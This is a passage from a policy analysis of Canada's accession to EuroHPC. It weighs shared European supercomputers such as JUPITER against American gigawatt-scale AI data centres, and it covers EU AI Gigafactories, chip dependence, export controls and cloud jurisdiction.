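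A joint research project is more plausible, perhaps with European universities on languages that Cohere's models handle badly. But the merged company gains little from Canada's membership, because Aleph Alpha, as a German company, could already apply to EuroHPC before Canada joined.

### The agreements with Britain

Canada had tried a looser form of cooperation before. In January 2024 it signed a memorandum on AI compute with the United Kingdom, covering access to computing capacity, environmental sustainability, joint research and training. The two governments committed only to "exploring opportunities" on access, according to EPCC (2025), the supercomputing centre at the University of Edinburgh.

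In November 2025 EPCC and the Digital Research Alliance signed a more specific agreement to compare how they allocate time to researchers and companies, schedule jobs and protect sensitive data. It also allows their staff to sit on each other's review committees. This is useful for Canada, which is about to build its largest public computer, but it does not give Canadian researchers time on British machines. Canadians can apply for time through EuroHPC under published rules, though EuroHPC offers less advice on how Canada should run its own system.

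### Spending abroad or at home

The best argument for spending some money on EuroHPC is that its JUPITER supercomputer is running now, while the Canadian machine will not open before 2028. Solomon said in December 2025 that his responsibility was to get Canadian researchers the "most advanced" access.

If Canadians won 5% of the EU's time on JUPITER, they would get about 5.2 million GPU hours a year, nearly as much as Fir can supply. At C$4 an hour, that time would be worth C$21 million a year. Canada has not disclosed its payments to EuroHPC, but this estimate gives a rough benchmark for judging them once it does.

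Sean Mullin, a former economic adviser to the prime minister who helped design Canada's compute strategy, told Josh Scott that the 500-megawatt plan for domestic compute addressed a "chicken-and-egg" problem, in which start-ups can't get compute because nobody will build it for them. In the same article, Jaxson Khan of the firm Aperture AI said that such capacity could be "a strong competitive advantage" if Canada set the terms well. Both were discussing the budget, and neither argued against joining EuroHPC.

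Compute at home has advantages that EuroHPC can't match. Canada decides who uses it, a company can keep renting it after its model is finished, and the engineers who learn to run it stay in the country. Ottawa also would not count JUPITER as sovereign under SCIP, which requires a machine in Canada under Canadian control, or under the Access Fund, which requires a Canadian-owned provider.

Vass Bednar, who runs the Canadian Shield Institute, a think tank on economic sovereignty, raised a different concern in December 2025. Bednar welcomed a "coalition of the willing" but asked what else Canada would do, since it had been reluctant to take on the big technology companies for fear of American retaliation. Sharing a supercomputer does little to address that reluctance.

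Canada can also contribute to EuroHPC while spending much of that money at home, because it can go to Canadian researchers. Funding EuroHPC would compete directly with funding computing in Canada only if Canada bought a guaranteed share of a European machine, which it has not announced any plan to do. It has already set aside C$890 million for its own supercomputer, so it would need a good reason to buy part of a European one, such as a long delay at home.

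## Whether shared computers reduce dependence on the United States

Canada's entry into EuroHPC changed who may apply for time on some of the GPUs that Canada and the EU already had, but it added no new ones. If the step gives either side more weight in AI, as stated in Loupia's headline, that weight must come from better use of existing machines or from larger projects that follow.

Canada and the EU together have a small share of the world's AI compute. *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a summary by the bank MUFG of data from Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve, puts the American share at 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at less than 5%. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* draws on customs records for a newer estimate, from October 2026, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. BCG's *Data centres are the new critical infrastructure* puts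 Canada's AI capacity at 0.3 gigawatts, out of roughly 20 gigawatts worldwide, which gives Canada a share of roughly 1.5%.

A country's share of the world's AI compute depends on how compute is measured. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, puts China's share at about 11% by electrical power but only 5% by computing speed, because Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work. Europe and the United States use the same chips, so the choice of measure doesn't affect the comparison between them.

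Europe 2031 puts Europe's share of the world's AI compute at about 5%, counting countries such as Norway and the United Kingdom. That may be too high, because the project expects Europe to have only about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026. It puts world capacity at about 30 gigawatts at the start of that year, growing 2.2-fold annually, which would make 66 gigawatts by the year's end and reduce Europe's share to 3%. On these figures, Canada and Europe together have between 4% and 7% of the world's AI compute, the same share as on 29 October.

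### A gigawatt site and JUPITER

The largest American AI data centres now have a capacity of about a gigawatt each, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Amazon owns one of them, in New Carlisle, Indiana, which the AI company Anthropic uses. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* put it at 1,037 megawatts and 818,000 H100-equivalents in October 2026. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of an Nvidia H100 GPU, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. JUPITER's roughly 24,000 GPUs have the same basic design as the H100, so each counts as about one H100-equivalent.

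With the assumptions used earlier for JUPITER, 30 days at New Carlisle provide

818,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 8.5 × 10^26 FLOPs.

In a month, New Carlisle could perform 34 times as many operations as JUPITER's 2.5 × 10^25. It could do JUPITER's month of work in about 21 hours. At 20 training tokens per parameter, a month would be enough to train a model with 2.7 trillion parameters on New Carlisle, compared with 460 billion on JUPITER.

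| Site | H100-equivalents | FLOPs in 30 days at 40% of peak | Multiple of JUPITER |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, Germany | 24,000 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1 |
| Sines, Portugal | 32,000 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.3 |
| EuroHPC's six largest machines together | 40,000 | 4.2 × 10^25 | 1.7 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 818,000 | 8.5 × 10^26 | 34 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 1,019,000 | 1.1 × 10^27 | 42 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis, Tennessee | 1,475,000 | 1.5 × 10^27 | 61 |

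Epoch AI estimates the figures for the American sites from satellite images, permits and similar evidence. It reports in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. If its estimates of computing speed are as good, New Carlisle probably has between 24 and 48 times the computing speed of JUPITER. Operators of the American sites don't necessarily use a whole site to train one model, but JUPITER's operators also have to divide its time among hundreds of research groups.

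EuroHPC's six largest machines together have about a twentieth of New Carlisle's capacity. If Canadians won 5% of the EU's time on JUPITER, as assumed earlier, they would get 5.2 million GPU hours a year. New Carlisle supplies that much in under six and a half hours.

The gap is also growing quickly. When JUPITER opened in September 2025, the largest AI data centre in the world had about 300,000 H100-equivalents, or 12 to 13 times as many as JUPITER. By late November 2026, the largest had 61 times as many as JUPITER. Epoch AI calculates that the capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A public supercomputer mostly stays the size it was when it opened. If EuroHPC's planned new machines increase its AI capacity fivefold, the network will reach about 200,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of what New Carlisle already has.

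A count by location adds the Portuguese site in the table to Europe's share, even though Microsoft uses the site's chips, which belong to the British company Nscale. The site is already a third larger than JUPITER, and Epoch AI projects that it will have 470,000 H100-equivalents by September 2027. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which found the same 75% American share in early 2025, cautions against reading too much into counts by location, since customers can rent many systems remotely.

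*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) separates the activities that take place in a country from those of companies headquartered there. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of the recorded activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, but four of the activities take place in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov argue that neither kind of link gives a government control by itself. EuroHPC gives governments more control than most European data centres do, because public bodies own its exascale machines and decide who uses them.

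### Leicht's argument and the replies to it

On the eve of the summit, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, told Politico that for now shared compute "doesn't put a dent into the actual dependence". In the same comments, which Slashdot reproduced, Leicht called it one of the most obvious short-term steps for "middle powers", countries with some influence but without the resources of the United States or China. As long as the United States keeps building clusters of about a gigawatt, Leicht argued, cooperation will help only if it leads to construction on a huge scale.

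The reasoning seems to be that the leading AI models come from companies with sites like New Carlisle, and that letting a Canadian laboratory apply for time on JUPITER does not create such a site. A Canadian or European who wants the best model therefore still has to buy it from an American company. The numbers above support this. Leicht also made an exception for cooperation that leads to large construction projects, so the argument is against treating EuroHPC as a solution rather than against joining it.

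China is a partial counterexample. Its companies have built strong models with perhaps a tenth of the world's AI compute, and JUPITER could in principle have done DeepSeek-V3's final training run in a little over four days. But DeepSeek also needed compute to run experiments beforehand and serve users afterwards, and China still has at least twice as much compute as Europe by most of these estimates.

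#### Work that doesn't need a gigawatt

One well-supported reply is that most scientists and small companies don't need a gigawatt of computing power. JUPITER could train TildeOpen, the Latvian company's model for European languages, in about ten hours, and adapting an existing model takes far less. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), OLMo 3.1 Think, an open model with 32 billion parameters, does about as well on several benchmarks as Grok 4, which has nearly 90 times as many. The report credits careful selection and cleaning of the training data. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on 6 trillion tokens would take JUPITER about a day and a half. However, Grok 4 dates from July 2025, and the best models are now much more capable.

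Epoch AI also estimates that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. This is weaker support than it looks, because compute outside the leading laboratories isn't necessarily used for small jobs. A company like Meta needs enormous amounts to choose which advertisements and videos to show people. Epoch AI expects the top laboratories' share to grow, too.

The reply concerns a different kind of dependence from the one Leicht discusses. A biologist who gets time on LUMI has solved a real problem, but the laboratory may well go on using an American model to write its code. The start-up in Québec City could use 150,000 free GPU hours in place of hours it might otherwise have rented from an American cloud company. It would depend less on American companies for a few months, until the award ended and it needed somewhere to run the finished model.

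#### Skills

Another reply is that people learn to build and run large computers only by working with them. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. *Queen's signs MOU with Université de Sherbrooke*, from Queen's University, describes Queen's as the only Canadian university with researchers who have helped design and deploy some of the world's most powerful supercomputers. If so, few Canadians have the experience that the country's planned supercomputer will require. But Queen's is bidding to build that machine, so it stands to benefit from the claim.

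EuroHPC would help Canada build computing skills less than its size suggests. Canadians who win time on JUPITER will learn to write programs that run on thousands of GPUs, which is valuable, but they won't learn to buy, cool or repair the machine, because the staff in Jülich do that. The Digital Research Alliance's agreement with EPCC, the Edinburgh centre, is closer to what a future operator needs. Canada could also lose the people it trains, because American AI companies want to hire engineers who can keep 10,000 GPUs busy.

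#### Pooled demand

The most direct reply to Leicht's argument is that cooperation now could lead to bigger projects later. Building a data centre requires customers who commit in advance, and several governments together can commit to buying more than one can alone. *Canada needs data centres and its own cloud for AI sovereignty* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports on a University of Toronto analysis that made this case within Canada, proposing that the federal and provincial governments combine their computing purchases to encourage Canadian-owned infrastructure.

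BCG makes a similar argument about cooperation between countries. It thinks most countries cannot fully control every layer of AI, and that trusted partners who each contribute different layers can withstand disruption better than any could alone. BCG sells advice to companies and governments that might build such systems, but its argument can be judged without trusting BCG.

EuroHPC used pooled money to build JUPITER and is using it to build Alice Recoque. Each of these supercomputers costs about half a billion euros, while Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of the New Carlisle data center at $39.3 billion. To fund a site of that size, pooling would have to work at a scale tens of times larger than EuroHPC has tried for a single machine.

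### The AI Gigafactories

The EU is attempting that scale with its AI Gigafactories, large data centres that the Council added to EuroHPC's remit in January 2026. The Commission launched the call for them at the end of July. *The EU challenges the US and China over artificial intelligence* (Magenta, 2026) reports that the Commission will select up to seven sites and offer up to €10 billion of public money, which it hopes will attract at least €20 billion from private investors. Together these sums make the €30 billion that Politico reported, or about €4.3 billion for each of seven sites.

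Each gigafactory will probably use much less than a gigawatt, despite the name. The Commission had in mind 75,000 to 100,000 advanced processors at each site. When another 100,800 Nvidia B300 chips recently came into service at Abilene, the Texas site that Oracle runs for OpenAI, Epoch AI raised its estimates of the site's power by 206 megawatts, its computing capacity by 255,000 H100-equivalents and its cost by $7.8 billion. A gigafactory with 100,000 similar chips would be about a quarter of the size of Abilene today.

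Seven sites would have about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, somewhat more than Colossus 2 alone, but at Abilene's prices they would cost about $55 billion. At $1.17 to the euro, the €30 billion is about $35 billion, enough for some 450,000 chips, or 65,000 per site. That is below the Commission's range, so the consortia will need cheaper chips, more private money or fewer sites.

By European standards this would still be an enormous increase. A single full-size gigafactory would have six times the capacity of EuroHPC's six largest machines together, and nearly as much as the largest AI data centre in the world had when JUPITER opened. In a month it could supply

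255,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10^26 FLOPs,

or ten times what JUPITER can. A European company with most of a site to itself could train a serious model there. It would still be working with much less than its American competitors, since Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

#### Timetable and participants

Magenta reports that the sites could start operating from 2027, while Politico reports that construction is due that year. Both can be true only if the first sites open in stages or expand existing data centres, since a large new data centre usually takes more than a year to build.

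By mid-August, 18 of the 27 EU countries had signed an agreement to procure computing jointly, including Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Estonia. The Netherlands, which had not signed, prefers to leave such investment to the market and private companies, according to Kuiper (2026) in *To compute or not to compute?*. The Dutch position has some basis, since private developers account for most of the 21 gigawatts that Europe 2031 projects for the continent by 2031, and the gigafactories would add only about 1.4 gigawatts even if all seven reached full size. The objection is that private developers rent to whoever pays most, as at Sines.

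EuroHPC runs the selection, but Canada has no vote on it, and the call is for facilities in Europe. A Canadian company can join a consortium but can't lead one. The most likely partners are probably Canada's big pension funds, which BCG says already invest in data centres abroad. Neither side has announced whether Canadian researchers and start-ups will get time on the finished machines. The joint AI infrastructure in the summit documents is separate and, as Scott reported, still only a proposal.

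#### The case for building more

Kuiper, writing for the European Policy Centre, a think tank in Brussels, wants all 27 countries to take part. Kuiper concedes that data centres are largely automated and create few jobs directly, but argues that nearby compute supports other businesses. Kuiper also argues that Europe will have more say over the use of its data if it has alternatives to platforms "shaped by Silicon Valley values". The commentary gives no figures for either effect. Europe's say over its data also depends on who runs the data centres and whose models they run, and more capacity alone would not determine either.

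Europe 2031 argues that foreign governments and companies will hesitate to cut off a continent's access to AI if it owns a meaningful share of the world's compute. In the paper's more ambitious scenario, Europe raises its share to 15% by 2031, with most of the gain coming out of the American share. Total world capacity would hardly change, because the supply chain already produces AI chips at close to its maximum. Europe would therefore have to outbid American buyers for chips, and most of the sellers are also American.

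### Chips, and Europe's attempts to make its own

EuroHPC's six largest machines all use GPUs from Nvidia or AMD, and so will Alice Recoque. A Canadian who moves a project from Amazon's cloud to JUPITER therefore changes operators but still uses American-designed chips. Stanford HAI attributes more than 60% of the world's AI compute to Nvidia chips and much of the rest to chips designed by Google and Amazon. A Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all leading AI chips.

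The dependence extends to software. Many AI programs rely on CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs, and moving them to another maker's chips can take considerable work. LUMI has AMD chips, so its users have had to do some of that work. This gives EuroHPC experience in switching between suppliers, but Nvidia and AMD are both American.

Europe has some leverage of its own. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC needs for the most advanced chips, and Europe 2031 predicts that the supply of these machines will limit the growth of AI compute. Canada's membership in EuroHPC does not increase that leverage or give Canada a share in it.

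EuroHPC has also paid for research on European processors for years. The most advanced result, SiPearl's Rhea1 chip in JUPITER's smaller module, arrived several years later than planned. It is a general-purpose processor, so it can't replace the GPUs. SiPearl based it on designs from Arm, a British company with a Japanese majority owner, and TSMC manufactures it in Taiwan.

A second effort, DARE, began in 2025 with a budget of €240 million, less than half of JUPITER's. Its partners are designing a general-purpose processor, an accelerator for scientific work and a chip for running AI models. All three use RISC-V, an open standard for the basic instructions a processor carries out. Anyone can use the standard without a licence, so no foreign company can withdraw it. The partners still need a factory to make the chips, and software that will attract users.

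Chip factories may be harder to establish. BCG cites Germany, which offered nearly €10 billion in subsidies to attract advanced chip manufacturing. The attempt failed because of cost pressures and dependence on suppliers. BCG thinks Canada is unlikely to make chips at all and should concentrate on the resources that chipmaking requires.

Chip design is one area where accession could matter in the long run. Canadian researchers can now take part in EuroHPC's research projects, and Canada has relevant experience, since the AI chip designer Tenstorrent, which uses RISC-V, began in Toronto. But the Governing Board can restrict sensitive calls to protect EU interests, and processor design is an obvious candidate for restriction. Even if everything went well, a competitive European AI chip would be many years away.

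### Export controls and trade pressure

American law lets the US government control where these chips are exported. Since 2022, it has restricted exports of the most advanced ones to China and other "countries of concern" (Tavenner, 2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*). These restrictions do not target Canada or the EU.

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that would have capped sales of advanced AI chips to most countries. It exempted Canada and ten EU members, including Germany, France and Italy. The other 17 EU members would have faced limits, including Greece, Portugal and Czechia, which all host EuroHPC computers. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before companies had to comply with most of it.

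EuroHPC membership does not protect against a future rule of this kind. A chip for a machine in Jülich needs the same American permission if 39 countries share the machine instead of 38. Chips already running are safer because the United States can't easily take them back, although it could restrict repairs and software updates.

Washington can also apply pressure through trade policy. In March 2026 the US Trade Representative listed Canada's sovereign computing initiative among the trade barriers in its annual report, according to RBC, the Canadian bank. A country that spends public money to avoid American cloud companies may therefore face tougher US demands in negotiations on something else, such as cars or steel. Vass Bednar was referring to this fear of retaliation, and using a German supercomputer does not remove it.

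### Cloud services and American law

Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 85% of Canada's public cloud market, compared with 66% worldwide. CFJC Today's *U.S. big tech holds 85% of Canadian cloud market* (2026) attributes these figures to the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, a campaign group. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites an Oxford analysis which found that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI.

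These companies remain subject to American law abroad. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities with a warrant can require a provider under American jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored in Toronto or Frankfurt. American sanctions can also oblige a provider to stop serving a particular customer. The summit leaders expressed regret over the sanctions on the International Criminal Court, so they have that power in mind, at least in another context.

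EuroHPC membership makes the Canadians who use it less dependent on the United States. Public institutions run its computers, mostly under EU law, and an American court has no obvious way to order a German research centre to hand over a Canadian's training data. A company that prepares its data in Canada, trains its model on JUPITER and keeps the results on its own servers can avoid American cloud services altogether.

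Few companies work like that all the time. Most need email, databases and customer-facing services around the clock, and EuroHPC sells none of these. The amounts of computing are also modest. Canadians' share of JUPITER in the example above would be worth about C$21 million a year at commercial prices, a negligible amount of revenue for Amazon or Microsoft.

### AI models

The United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute behind frontier models, according to a chart that Dror Poleg compiled in August 2026 from Epoch AI's database of notable models. The database doesn't include every model, but the rest of the world's share is so small that a few omissions would hardly change the result. Canada and Europe have developers such as Cohere, but EuroHPC's awards are too small for them to compete at the frontier.

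Open models can reduce dependence on the United States, but not end it. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can download them, adapt the model and run it on any suitable computer. An American company can stop a customer from using a model on the company's servers, but it has no practical way to switch off a downloaded copy. EuroHPC's machines are large enough to adapt almost any open model, and to train smaller ones from scratch for languages that the big companies neglect.

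The developers of open models, many of them American or Chinese, still decide whether to publish their next ones. A Canadian hospital could adapt an open model on JUPITER and run it on its own servers for years without anyone's permission. The hospital would still need American chips, and its model would be less capable than the best commercial models.
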